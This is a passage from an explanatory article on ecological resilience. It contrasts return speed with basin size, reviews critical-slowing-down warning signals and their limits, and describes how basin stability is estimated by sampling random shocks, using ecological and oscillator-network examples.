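# Basin Stability and Ecological Resilience: Measuring How Large a Shock a System Absorbs

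## Two meanings of resilience

Resilience, the capacity to withstand disturbance, has two meanings in ecology and in the wider study of systems that change over time. Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to its usual condition after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it settles into another condition. For example, a lake's engineering resilience determines how quickly it clears after an ordinary storm, while its ecological resilience determines whether it would ever clear again after a hurricane tore out most of its plants. High resilience of one kind does not guarantee high resilience of the other. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling drew this distinction for populations of animals and plants in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). Several later measures quantify ecological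 resilience, including basin stability, which is the probability that a system returns after a shock drawn at random.

### A ball among valleys

The usual introduction to the subject is a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position represents the state of the system, which is the values of all the variables that describe it at one moment. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, use the amounts of grass, shrubs and livestock as the three variables for a rangeland. Left alone, the ball rolls to the bottom of its valley and stays there. That bottom is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all positions from which the ball would roll to it, and the ridge between two valleys is the basin boundary, or threshold. A shock is a sudden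 push, such as a fire or a disease that kills half the herd. The ball rolls back after the push unless it has crossed the ridge, in which case it rolls down into the next valley and stays there.

A system can have high resilience in one sense and low resilience in the other. Two hypothetical pastures each have grass on 70 percent of the ground in a normal year. The first recovers from a loss of five percentage points within a year, but shrubs take over if grass cover falls below 60 percent. The second needs five years to recover from the same loss, but shrubs take over only if cover falls below 20 percent. The first has higher engineering resilience because it recovers faster, while the second has higher ecological resilience because it can absorb a loss of 50 points rather than 10.

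The picture is too simple in ways that affect measurement. It can show only one or two variables, and most systems have many. With one variable the threshold is a single number, with two it is a curve, and with more it is a surface. When there are two or more variables, the distance to the threshold depends on the direction of the push. A rangeland might survive a large loss of grass but tip after a small loss of grass combined with a small gain in shrubs. Measuring the distance also requires choosing a common unit for quantities as different as tonnes of grass and head of cattle.

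A second difficulty is that many systems have no quantity that always decreases, as the height of a ball rolling downhill does. With one variable *x* that changes at a rate *f(x)*, a landscape always exists. Its height is *V(x)* = −∫ *f(x)* d*x*, its valleys are the attractors, and its hilltops are the thresholds. With two or more variables, there is usually no height function that generates the motion. Predators and prey are the standard example. Prey multiply, predators multiply after them, the prey crash, and the predators starve. The two populations can repeat this cycle indefinitely, which a ball that only rolls downhill cannot do.

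Holling dealt with this by drawing a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The missing slice represents prey densities too low for the prey to survive. Populations that start high on the bowl's wall swing so widely that they cross the gap and go extinct, even though the forces on them push toward the bottom. The set of safe starting states is therefore smaller than the bowl, and finding it requires following the populations through time, because the slope alone does not show which ones will cross the gap.

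An attractor can be a cycle or chaotic motion as well as a point. The founding papers included all three, but Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) complain in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, a review of abrupt ecological and social change, that the phrase "alternative stable states" leads people to think only of equilibria. Real systems are seldom on their attractor, because weather and human decisions keep them moving around inside the basin.

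### Pushing the ball and moving the ground

A shock changes the system's state, while a slow change alters the conditions that shape the basins, such as nutrient supply or climate. A slow change can leave the state almost the same while its basin becomes shallower and the edge moves closer. Walker and colleagues distinguish between a system crossing a threshold because its state changes and because the threshold itself moves.

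Their example is a lake that can be either clear or turbid. Farmers spread fertiliser and manure, phosphorus builds up in the watershed's soils, and over the years the basin of the clear state shrinks while that of the turbid state widens. Smaller and smaller shocks can then turn the lake turbid, until it becomes turbid with no shock at all. Rocha and colleagues reserve the term "tipping point" for the critical value of the condition (here, phosphorus) and "threshold" for the boundary between basins, though they note that many writers use the two interchangeably. They also describe hysteresis, in which the lake turns clear again at a different critical value from the one at which it turned turbid, so a manager who restores phosphorus to its level just before the shift may still have a turbid lake.

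The two routes call for different remedies. Chemically binding the phosphate in the water pushes the system in the other direction without changing the stability landscape, while changing how farmers use the land alters that landscape.

Holling found both kinds of change in the North American Great Lakes. He treated nutrient pollution as a change in conditions and fishing as something closer to an experiment on the state. Crews fished Lake Erie's herring heavily. The stock fell steeply in the early 1920s, before the worst decline in water quality, and did not recover when fishing eased. In Lake Michigan, the annual catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was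 built and was still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling's interpretation was that decades of harvest had already brought the trout close to a boundary with no obvious sign of trouble, and that some other surprise would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not arrived.

### From one word to two

In 1973 Holling criticized ecologists' habit, inherited from physics, of studying systems very close to equilibrium, where the mathematics is linear and therefore tractable. In the classical predator-prey models, populations settled down either from any starting numbers or from none. Holling and a colleague built a more realistic simulation that added time lags, predators whose appetite levels off, attacks that fall more heavily on some prey than on others, and a minimum density below which the prey cannot breed. This model had a bounded basin. Populations that started inside it returned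 to equilibrium, while the prey died out if they started outside it.

Holling concluded that ecologists needed two terms. "Stability" would mean the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system would be more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. "Resilience" would mean the ability to absorb change and persist. He also sketched two measures of resilience. For shocks, he used the area of the basin, since a chance shift in the state is less likely to end outside a larger basin. For slow change, he used the height of the lowest point on the basin's rim, as a gauge of how much the underlying forces would have to change before every path led to extinction. He conceded that both measures require immense knowledge of the system, which ecologists would seldom have.

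In a 1984 review, the ecologist Stuart Pimm used "resilience" for the property that Holling had called stability. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016), which Pimm co-wrote, restates his definition of resilience as the rate at which a system returns to equilibrium. Ecologists often measure it by the return time, the time a disturbance takes to decay to a specified fraction of its initial size, so a shorter return time means higher resilience. Pimm listed resilience as one of five components of stability, along with whether the system returns at all, how much it varies, how long it persists in one state and how far a disturbance displaces it.

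Holling (1996) distinguished the two meanings by calling them engineering resilience and ecological resilience, in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, a chapter in a National Academy of Engineering volume. He defined engineering resilience as resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it, though later writers mostly use the term only for the speed. He defined ecological resilience as the magnitude of disturbance that a system can absorb before different variables and processes control its behaviour.

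He argued that the choice between them depends on whether one assumes that more than one stable state exists. If a system has a single attractor whose basin includes every possible state, it returns after a shock of any size. There is then no largest absorbable shock to measure, only quantities near the equilibrium, chiefly the speed of return. An engineer who designs a machine to have one operating state can reasonably measure only those quantities. But if there is a second attractor, we cannot infer from the speed of recovery after small disturbances how large a disturbance the system can absorb. Ecologists have not often studied this limit. Of the 354 studies of ecological stability that Donohue and colleagues surveyed in seven leading journals, only 15 percent took account of the magnitude of the disturbance.

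Walker and colleagues then divided ecological resilience into four aspects. Latitude is how much a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, roughly the width of the valley. Resistance is how hard it is to move the system, which corresponds to the steepness of the valley's sides. Precariousness is how close the system currently is to a threshold. Panarchy is the influence of what happens at larger and smaller scales, as when farming across a whole watershed reshapes the basins of one lake. A system can have high latitude and still be precarious, because a ball can sit close to the edge of a very wide valley, and a shock towards that edge then needs to be only as large as the remaining gap. None of the four aspects measures whether the state is desirable. A turbid lake can also be resilient, which makes it harder to clear.

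### The price of constancy

According to the 1996 chapter, people who manage a living system for steady output tend to raise its engineering resilience, or at least keep it high, while reducing its ecological resilience.

Holling's first case is the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa. Herds of wild herbivores used to graze them in intense bursts, with periods of recovery in between. Two groups of grasses coexisted there. One has deep roots and tolerates both grazing and drought. The other grows faster and is more attractive to grazers, but it carries much of its mass above ground and suffers in a drought. Heavy grazing favoured the deep-rooted grasses and the recovery periods favoured the fast-growing ones, so both persisted. Ranchers then replaced the bursts with cattle at a moderate, constant density. This gave the fast-growing grasses a constant advantage, and the deep-rooted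 species declined, along with the soil and the capacity to hold water that they had protected. Output rose in the short term, but a drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn the land over to woody shrubs.

The other case is the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the conifers of eastern Canada. Birds and parasites normally keep its numbers very low. When stands of balsam fir are mature and several unusually dry years follow one another, the budworm escapes this control and kills much of the mature fir. Holling counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, but spruce and birch gain during an outbreak because the budworm harms them less or not at all. These violent swings preserve the mixture of trees, and in 1973 Holling called the forest highly unstable and, for that reason, enormously resilient. An outbreak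 counts as a departure from the basin if the system includes only the budworm and its predators, because their low equilibrium is lost, but it is part of the normal cycle if the system is the forest over a century.

During the 1950s and 1960s, managers sprayed insecticide to damp the swings. Spraying kept trees alive and encouraged the industry to build more pulp mills. It also left moderate infestation across large, increasingly uniform areas of foliage, and Holling judged that this exposed the forest to a worse outbreak than any before. However, the crisis he reports from New Brunswick was a timber shortage. In the late 1970s, a forest inventory found too little timber to supply the existing mills, after years of heavy cutting and slow budworm damage.

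In both histories, production became steadier and the system then became more vulnerable. The mechanism is clear in the grassland, where constant grazing removes the plants that buffer drought. The histories are weaker evidence for the other half of the claim, about engineering resilience, because Holling gives no return times for either system before and after management. He is also cautious on this point, writing that ecological resilience falls "even though engineering resilience might be great."

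He then looked for a counterexample and chose body temperature. Birds and mammals keep theirs within a narrow band, close to the lethal limit, and have flourished. He collected the ranges of internal temperature that animals can survive from the physiological literature, and grouped the animals by how much variation they experience. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, whose surroundings vary most, about 30 for cold-blooded water animals, and about 20 for birds and mammals. He concluded that reducing variability in a living system "inevitably" lowers the resilience of the regulated part.

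The three rounded figures are compatible with the hypothesis and illustrate it well, but they are too little evidence for so general a law. Holling gives no table of species, no spread within the groups and no references for the underlying measurements. Three groups would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The groups also differ in ancestry, habitat and metabolism, any of which might narrow the tolerable range. The cause could also run the other way, since an animal whose chemistry works only in a narrow temperature range has more to gain from regulating its temperature. Above all, a comparison between lineages that evolved separately over many millions of years does not show what happens inside one forest when a manager suppresses its fluctuations for twenty years.

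The example better illustrates a point that Holling and his later co-authors make, that a narrow basin can be safe. Five separate mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to the generation of heat, hold a mammal's temperature steady, and their working ranges overlap. In the terms of Walker and colleagues, the body is very precarious because it is near the edge of its basin, but also very resistant because strong feedbacks make that edge hard to reach. They add that fisheries and farms have not evolved for a comparable time to acquire such feedbacks, so nobody should count on finding them there.

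### How common are alternative stable states?

All of this assumes that an ecosystem can have more than one stable state. Holling's evidence in 1973 came mostly from populations that had failed to recover. In Windermere, an English lake, an experimental fishery begun in 1939 drastically reduced the perch. Trapping in the northern basin ended in 1947, but the perch had still not returned to their old numbers when he wrote. A 17-year experiment on grazing land in the western United States showed that once trees were large and dense enough to use up the soil's moisture, removing the cattle did not bring back the grass. Holling acknowledged that his sample was biased, that few cases had long records, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

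A system that does not return to its earlier state after a shock does not necessarily have a second attractor. It may be recovering slowly, a possibility Holling allowed for the sturgeon of the Great Lakes, which grow slowly and mature late. Or external conditions may have changed and moved its only attractor. The case for two attractors is firm only where both states can persist under the same external conditions. Rocha and colleagues cite later field evidence from lakes, coral reefs, kelp forests and grasslands, and some of it roughly meets this standard. Studies of tropical vegetation put the shift from forest to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year and the reverse shift at about 2,000. Between those figures, either kind of vegetation could apparently persist, as expected under hysteresis, provided that soils and other local conditions do not explain the difference. Other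 thresholds on their list are weaker evidence. For example, many fish die when dissolved oxygen falls below two millilitres per litre, but this limit alone does not establish that the water has two stable states.

Rocha and colleagues report that earlier syntheses left it unclear whether such shifts are rare or common, and that some researchers doubt the concept is useful outside theory because thresholds are hard to observe. Donohue and colleagues accept that some ecosystems have tipping points but see no evidence that these are ubiquitous. In the large literature on how species loss affects plant growth and nutrient cycling, they find steady degradation and no clear threshold. Even when a model has several stable states, a move between them may matter little in practice. In the spatially patterned ecosystems that *The effect of climate change on the resilience of ecosystems* (2020) analyses,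 some predicted shifts hardly alter the system's productivity.

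## Return speed and why it can miss a shrinking basin

Return speed is the easier kind of resilience to measure, because small disturbances reveal it and nobody has to push the system near a threshold. In some systems it also indicates how far away the threshold is, but in others the basin can shrink to almost nothing while the system still recovers from small disturbances as fast as ever.

### From a small disturbance to a return time

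In a system with one variable *x* that changes at a rate *f(x)*, *f* is zero at the attractor. Very close to the attractor, *f* is approximately a straight line, so a small deviation *y* from the attractor obeys d*y*/d*t* ≈ λ*y*, where λ is the slope of *f* at the attractor. The solution is *y(t)* = *y(0)* exp(λ*t*). If λ is negative, the deviation decays to 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of its original size after a time of −1/λ, which is called the return time.

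With several variables, a matrix called the Jacobian, *J*, replaces the slope. It describes how each variable's rate of change responds to a small change in any of the variables, including itself. The solutions of the linear equations are combinations of exponentials exp(λ*t*), one for each eigenvalue λ of *J*. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part sets the speed of growth or decay and its imaginary part sets the speed of oscillation. The attractor is stable against small disturbances if every real part is negative. After a while only the slowest-decaying component matters, so the return time is −1/λ, where λ is now the largest real part, the one closest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −4, the return time is 2. This method works for an attractor that is a single point, while cycles and chaotic attractors need more elaborate tools.

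The return time describes the end of the recovery and can be misleading about its beginning. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) gives a bound on the deviation at time *t*, which is at most *C* exp(λ*t*) times its initial size. The constant *C* can be larger than one, so a disturbance may grow before it dies out. Reactivity is the fastest initial growth rate, relative to its size, that any small disturbance can have. If size is measured by ordinary straight-line distance, reactivity equals the largest eigenvalue of (*J* + *J*ᵀ)/2, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged.

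A small example shows how far the two measures can differ. Let the deviations of two variables follow d*y*₁/d*t* = −*y*₁ + 10*y*₂ and d*y*₂/d*t* = −2*y*₂. The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the return time is 1. The reactivity is about 3.5, so some disturbances grow quickly at first. If a shock displaces *y*₂ by one unit, *y*₂ decays from the start but drives *y*₁ up to a peak of 2.5 after about 0.7 time units, after which *y*₁ also decays. Without the coupling term 10*y*₂, the return time would still be 1, but every disturbance would shrink from the start. In a real system with a threshold two units away along *y*₁, a shock of one unit along *y*₂ might be enough to cross it. The linear equations hold only near the attractor, so they cannot show whether it would.

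### Critical slowing down

Return time became popular as a warning signal because it lengthens as slowly changing conditions bring a system closer to a tipping point. Van Nes and Scheffer explain why in the technical appendix to *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator* (2007). At a tipping point the equilibrium changes from stable to unstable, so exactly there it neither attracts nor repels nearby states, and the recovery rate is zero. Before the tipping point the rate is above zero. If the equations are continuous, the rate has to pass through all the values in between, so recovery becomes slower and slower as the tipping point approaches, which is called critical slowing down. They credit the general proof, for continuous differential equations, to a 1984 paper by Wissel.

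An observer can detect slower recovery without disturbing the system, because weather and other small random events already disturb it. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the two standard formulas. If random pushes of constant strength σ keep hitting a system with a negative λ, the variance of its fluctuations is −σ²/2λ, and the correlation between its states at two moments a time τ apart is exp(λτ). If λ rises from −1 to −0.1, the variance becomes ten times as large, and the correlation over one unit of time rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Both increase because the system has not yet recovered from the last several pushes when the next one arrives, so their effects accumulate and each state resembles the one shortly before it.

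Both formulas assume that the random pushes are short compared with the return time, and that the return time is short compared with the slow change in conditions. Otherwise the system never settles into fluctuations that an observer could characterise. When these assumptions roughly hold, the effect occurs in real systems as well as in the equations. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues tested it in a laboratory microcosm in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, and *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* reports larger and longer fluctuations in yeast populations close to collapse.

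### Two models with opposite answers

The simplest model with a tipping point is d*x*/d*t* = μ − *x*², where μ is the slowly changing condition. When μ is positive, there are two equilibria, an attractor at √μ and a threshold at −√μ. If *x* starts above the threshold, it returns to √μ. If it starts below, it falls without limit, which represents a move to some other state that the equation leaves out. As μ declines to zero, the attractor and the threshold meet and disappear in a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

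The slope of μ − *x*² is −2*x*, which equals −2√μ at the attractor *x* = √μ, so the return rate is 2√μ. The distance from the attractor to the threshold at *x* = −√μ is also 2√μ. In this model, someone who measured only the recovery from tiny disturbances could therefore work out the size of the largest tolerable shock.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, the letter that introduced basin stability and a way to estimate it by sampling, built a model for which this does not work. It is a stylised version of the Amazon. Deep-rooted trees draw up soil water and release it into the air, which increases rainfall and helps more trees to grow. Forest therefore supports itself if it covers enough ground, and dies back if it does not. Let *C* be the fraction of the land under forest, *r* the growth rate and *m* the death rate:

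d*C*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *C*)*C* − *mC* when *C* is above a critical cover *C*crit,

d*C*/d*t* = −*mC* when *C* is below it.

The forest attractor is at 1 − *m*/*r*, and the slope there is *m* − *r*. Neither depends on the threshold *C*crit. With *r* = 1 and *m* = 0.2, forest cover settles at 0.8, the slope is −0.8 and the return time is 1.25. Menck and colleagues assume that the threshold rises in proportion to aridity. If a drying climate raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, the loss of cover that the forest can tolerate falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and a fire or clearing that the forest would once have survived can now turn it into savanna.

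| Model | Condition | Attractor | Threshold | Return time | Tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | μ = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fold | μ = 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fold | μ = 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Forest–savanna | moist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Forest–savanna | drier | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Forest–savanna | very dry | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.1 |

The variance and autocorrelation depend on the same slope, so they also stay constant in the forest, at least while the random fluctuations are too small to reach the threshold. When the threshold reaches 0.8, the forest state disappears with no slowing of recovery beforehand.

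Return time also misranks the forest model's two attractors. The slope at the savanna state, where *C* = 0, is −0.2, so its return time is 5, four times the forest's. Yet in the very dry case the savanna can absorb a gain in cover of almost 0.7 before it turns into forest, while the forest can absorb a loss of only 0.1.

Even in the fold model, the exact match between return rate and distance to the threshold depends on the choice of time unit. If every process ran ten times as fast, the equation would be d*x*/d*t* = 10(μ − *x*²). The system would return ten times as fast, but the threshold would not move. A falling return rate can therefore be evidence that a system's basin is shrinking if the general pace of its processes has stayed the same. We can learn little about whether a grassland or a forest has the wider basin by comparing their return rates.

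### How generic is slow recovery?

Van Nes and Scheffer call slow recovery a generic indicator, and they have evidence for it. They analysed six ecological models. Three have a fold, and in the other three, two equilibria cross and exchange stability, which in most ecological models means that a species dies out. For four simple models, including one of grazing and one of plants in shallow lakes, they also compared the recovery rate with the size of the basin, measured as the distance to the unstable equilibrium that bounds it. In many such models, recovery starts to slow far from the tipping point and continues to slow smoothly.

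Menck and colleagues cite this work but contradict it. They call return rates "unreliable proxies" for stability against large shocks, and add that these rates can fail in the same way for a damped, driven pendulum as for their forest.

Wissel's proof does not cover the forest model, because it needs continuous equations and the model's growth switches on abruptly at the critical cover. One could fairly object that no real forest has such a switch, since rainfall would decline gradually as trees disappeared. But smoothing the switch does little to improve the indicator. Suppose that growth rises along an S-shaped curve, from a tenth to nine tenths of its full strength over about four percentage points of cover, centred on the old critical value. The equations are now continuous, so the theorem applies. As the centre of the switch moves from 0.2 to 0.7, the tolerable loss falls from 0.61 to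 0.09, while the return rate falls only from 0.800 to 0.799. Recovery slows noticeably only when the forest has almost no margin left. With the centre at 0.75, the return time has risen from 1.25 to 1.5, but the tolerable loss is only 0.03.

For return speed to track basin size, the forces that shape the threshold must also have a noticeable effect at the attractor; continuity alone is not enough. In the fold model, a single parabola determines both, so the threshold cannot change without changing the slope at the attractor. In the forest model, the feedback between trees and rain acts only within a narrow band of cover, so return speed well above that band does not depend on where the band lies. Menck and colleagues need to assume only that some real systems have such localised feedbacks. Their one model is enough to refute the claim that return speed always tracks basin size, but neither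 it nor the models that van Nes and Scheffer chose can show how many ecosystems behave like the forest and how many like the fold.

Slowing down can also occur when no collapse is approaching. Van Nes and Scheffer themselves note that it precedes the onset of regular cycles and other non-catastrophic changes, and that it can even appear where a system merely becomes more sensitive to its conditions. Kefi and colleagues (2013) concluded that indicators specific to catastrophic shifts were still lacking and proposed treating slow recovery as a more general sign that stability may be declining.

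Morr and colleagues analysed a predator-prey model in which the return time gives a false warning and then misses the actual collapse. The prey cannot grow below a minimum density *E*. As *E* rises towards about 0.398, the return time lengthens without limit. At that value the steady populations give way to a stable cycle in which both species survive. Coexistence ends only at about 0.423, when the cycle touches the edge of its own basin. The ordinary return time does not apply to a cycle, so it gives no second warning. Basin size is also a poor warning here, because the share of starting states that lead to coexistence is still well above zero just before the collapse and then drops to zero at once. By contrast, in Morr and colleagues' model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current that carries warm water north, the return time lengthens and the basin shrinks together as more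 fresh water enters the ocean, so either would serve as a warning.

### Faster return, smaller basin

In the forest model, the return speed stays constant while the basin shrinks. In *Deeper but smaller*, Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2023) found a system in which the return speed increases as the basin shrinks.

They simulated a ring of 83 identical oscillators. Each has a phase, like the angle of a clock hand, and interacts with two neighbours on each side. Pairwise coupling pulls an oscillator's phase towards that of each neighbour. They added three-way coupling, in which the pull depends on the phases of two neighbours together and can't be split into separate pairwise pulls. The attractors of interest are the twisted states, in which the phase advances by equal steps around the ring and makes a whole number of turns, *q*. Full synchrony is *q* = 0.

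The eigenvalues of the twisted states can be calculated exactly. Pairwise coupling alone supports twisted states of up to 11 turns. With three-way coupling four times as strong as pairwise coupling, every twisted state up to 33 turns is stable, and the stable share of all twisted states can rise from under 30 percent to over 80 percent. The system also returns to full synchrony faster. Linearising the equations around full synchrony gives a return rate proportional to 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the strength of the three-way coupling relative to the pairwise coupling, so small disturbances die out nine times as fast at *s* = 4 as at *s* = 0.

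Then they started the system from 100,000 random arrangements of the phases and counted how many runs ended in each state. With pairwise coupling only, every run ended in a twisted state, most often full synchrony. As the three-way coupling grew, other attractors appeared, and soon nearly all the runs ended in them. Some of these attractors combine an ordered stretch of the ring with a disordered one, and at the strongest couplings the whole ring is disordered. The twisted states remained, and most attracted more strongly than before, but runs from random starts almost never reached them. The same happened to full synchrony in randomly wired networks, where the competing states at moderate coupling were mostly arrangements of two opposed clusters.

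The return is faster partly because there is more coupling, but extra coupling alone does not shrink a basin. Making the pairwise coupling nine times as strong, with no three-way coupling, would also speed up the return ninefold, but it would only rescale time and leave every basin unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinkage mainly to the additional attractors. The space of possible phases is finite, so more attractors mean a smaller average basin, and disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. They leave open whether other kinds of nonlinear coupling would have the same effect. Their evidence also comes from starting points drawn from the entire space of phases. A system that faces only modest shocks around synchrony might never reach the other attractors.

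The trade-off is not inevitable even in this model. Wang, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure*, ran the same ring from 160,000 random starts and found a range of moderate coupling in which twisted states still attract nearly every run. The share of each twisted state hardly changed there as the coupling grew, but random noise took longer to dislodge the system from each. Above a critical strength of three-way coupling, which is higher when pairwise coupling is stronger, the disordered states dominated as before. Stronger local attraction can therefore occur with either a constant or a collapsing basin, and only a test with large disturbances can distinguish the two cases.

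### Recent assessments of the warning signals

Reviewers still consider slowing down one of the most widely used warning signals. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a 2025 review, describes successful applications in many disciplines as well as notable limitations. Much of the newer research is about when the signals become visible, even in systems where the theory behind them holds.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, start from the fold model and suppose that the observer records a mixture of the critical variable and others that fluctuate steadily and are unrelated to the tipping point. The variance of the record is then a constant plus a term proportional to 1/√μ, which grows as the system approaches the tipping point. The growing term always dominates close enough to the tipping point, but further away the constant can hide its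 growth.

Their formula gives an estimate of how much warning is lost. Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance has risen by 50 percent. If the record contains only the critical variable, this happens when μ has fallen to 44 percent of its starting value. If irrelevant fluctuations make up nine tenths of the variance at the start, the critical part must grow to six times its starting value to produce the same rise, and by then μ is below 3 percent of its starting value. An observer who mistakes the mixture for the critical variable will also overestimate the remaining distance.

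The choice of variable also matters if the system has inertia, as a swinging pendulum does. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the variance of the position then grows without limit as the system approaches the tipping point, while the variance of the velocity stays constant. Inertia can also make successive positions so alike from the start that their correlation can rise only a little. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that failing to detect a signal does not rule out an approaching transition.

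*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases in which one system tips another, and an observer can anticipate the first tipping but not the second. It also warns that an analyst with enough freedom to choose the variable, filter and alarm level can find a signal before nearly any historical transition, but the tuned indicator may then give false alarms or miss the next transition.

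Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, add the practical objection that many proposed warning methods require longer and better records than ecologists have. They also describe transitions without a gradual approach to a tipping point. These can be caused by a single large shock, or by conditions changing so fast that the system's state can't keep up with the moving basin.

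## Estimating basin stability by sampling shocks

To estimate basin stability, an analyst applies many random shocks to a simulation of the system and counts how often it returns to the attractor. The analyst doesn't have to infer the size of the basin from behaviour near there. Menck and colleagues designed the measure to work even for systems with hundreds of variables, where nobody can draw the basin or calculate its boundary.

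### A probability that depends on the shocks

Suppose a system is on its attractor *A* when a shock suddenly moves it to another state *x*. The shock distribution, μ, states how likely the shock is to leave the system in each part of the space of states. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, define basin stability as the probability mass that this distribution places on the basin *B(A)*:

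*S(A)* = μ(*B(A)*) = ∫ 1*B*(*x*) dμ(*x*)

Here 1*B*(*x*) equals 1 if *x* lies in the basin and 0 if it does not. *S* is the probability that the system returns to *A*. If the distribution is uniform over a bounded region, *S* is the fraction of that region's volume that lies in the basin.

Basin stability can depend heavily on the distribution of shocks. The drier forest of the previous section settles at 80 percent cover but dies back if cover falls below 45 percent. Its basin stability is 0.55 if a shock is equally likely to leave any cover from 0 to 100 percent, but 1 if the only shocks are fires that remove at most 30 percentage points of cover. Both figures are correct, so a basin stability value means little unless the shock distribution is stated with it.

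Ecologists had usually thought of resilience as the width of the basin in a particular direction. Menck and colleagues object that in a system with many variables, no single direction obviously matters most, and that the strength and direction of the next shock are uncertain. Basin stability is a probability that accounts for shocks in all directions. But the measure discards the basin's shape, so a small shock in some rare direction may still push a system with high basin stability out of the basin.

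### The procedure and its error

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw *N* states independently from the shock distribution.
2. Start the simulation from each state and run it until its destination is clear.
3. Count the number of runs, *M*, that return to the attractor.
4. Divide *M* by *N*.

The second step needs a rule for deciding when a run's destination is clear. Morr and colleagues first locate the attractors, then stop each run once it comes within a small distance of one. A time limit is simpler, but if it is too short, slow returns will be counted as failures.

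The sampling error follows from each run having only two outcomes. If a return scores 1 and a failure scores 0, one run has mean *S* and variance *S*(1 − *S*). The average of *N* independent runs has the same mean and a variance *N* times smaller, so its standard error is √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*). This is largest when *S* is 0.5, so with 500 runs the standard error is at most 0.5/√500, or about 0.0224, whatever the true value of *S*. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

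The number of variables does not appear in the formula because, as Schultz and colleagues explain, the procedure estimates only how much of the distribution falls inside the basin, not where its edges are. Calculating the volume geometrically would be far harder. According to Menck and colleagues, the best algorithms take a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the number of variables and work only for convex shapes, and the basins in their networks are not convex.

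Morr and colleagues give the same 1/√*N* convergence for basin stability. They also warn that the number of starting states needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, but that warning is about mapping whole basins, which includes finding every attractor and measuring distances to the boundary. A larger system does make each run slower, and the system may take longer to settle.

Their software can also use one batch of runs for several shock distributions. It draws starting states uniformly from a region that covers all the distributions, records where each state leads, and then weights each state by its probability under the chosen distribution. The formula for the standard error does not apply directly to a weighted estimate. If the weights concentrate on a few runs, the estimate is only about as precise as one from those few runs.

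### When every run returns

The standard error is misleading if every run returns. The estimate is then 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, even though the sample may have missed fatal shocks.

A bound on the failure rate is more useful in this case. Let *f* be the true probability that a shock is fatal. The chance that *N* independent runs all return is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to exp(−*fN*) when *f* is small. It falls to 5 percent when *fN* equals ln 20, or about 3. So if no run fails, the failure rate is below 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 500 clean runs, the bound is about 0.6 percent. Showing that fewer than 1 shock in 10,000 is fatal takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the same claim requires about 47,000 runs.

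Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of a small probability *f* is about 1/√(*Nf*), so estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs. All these figures apply only to the given model and to shocks drawn from the stated distribution. Thirty thousand runs without a failure under moderate shocks are no evidence about severe shocks, or about a real system that the model describes badly.

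### Regular and random networks

Menck and colleagues first applied the method at scale to a puzzle about synchrony. The generators of a power grid have to turn at a common frequency, and groups of neurons fire together when the brain communicates and remembers. The standard theory implied that random wiring is best for synchrony, but brains and power grids are wired much more regularly.

Their networks start as a ring of 100 oscillators, each linked to its eight nearest neighbours. Each link is then rewired to a random node with probability *p*. The network is a regular ring at *p* = 0 and random at *p* = 1. In between, a few shortcuts join distant parts of a mostly regular ring, a pattern called a small world. Every node is a Rössler oscillator, a standard three-variable model of chaotic motion. In the synchronous state, all 100 oscillators follow the same chaotic path together.

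The standard theory considers only tiny deviations from synchrony. It splits them into independent patterns, each with its own eigenvalue λ of the Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are linked. For these oscillators, a pattern dies out if the coupling strength *K* times λ lies between 0.1232 and 4.663. A single value of *K* can satisfy this for every pattern only if the largest eigenvalue is less than 37.85 times the smallest nonzero one. Researchers therefore used this ratio to measure synchronizability, with lower values better. The ratio is about 94 for the unrewired ring, so no coupling strength keeps the ring synchronous. Shortcuts lower the ratio, and it keeps falling until the network is fully random.

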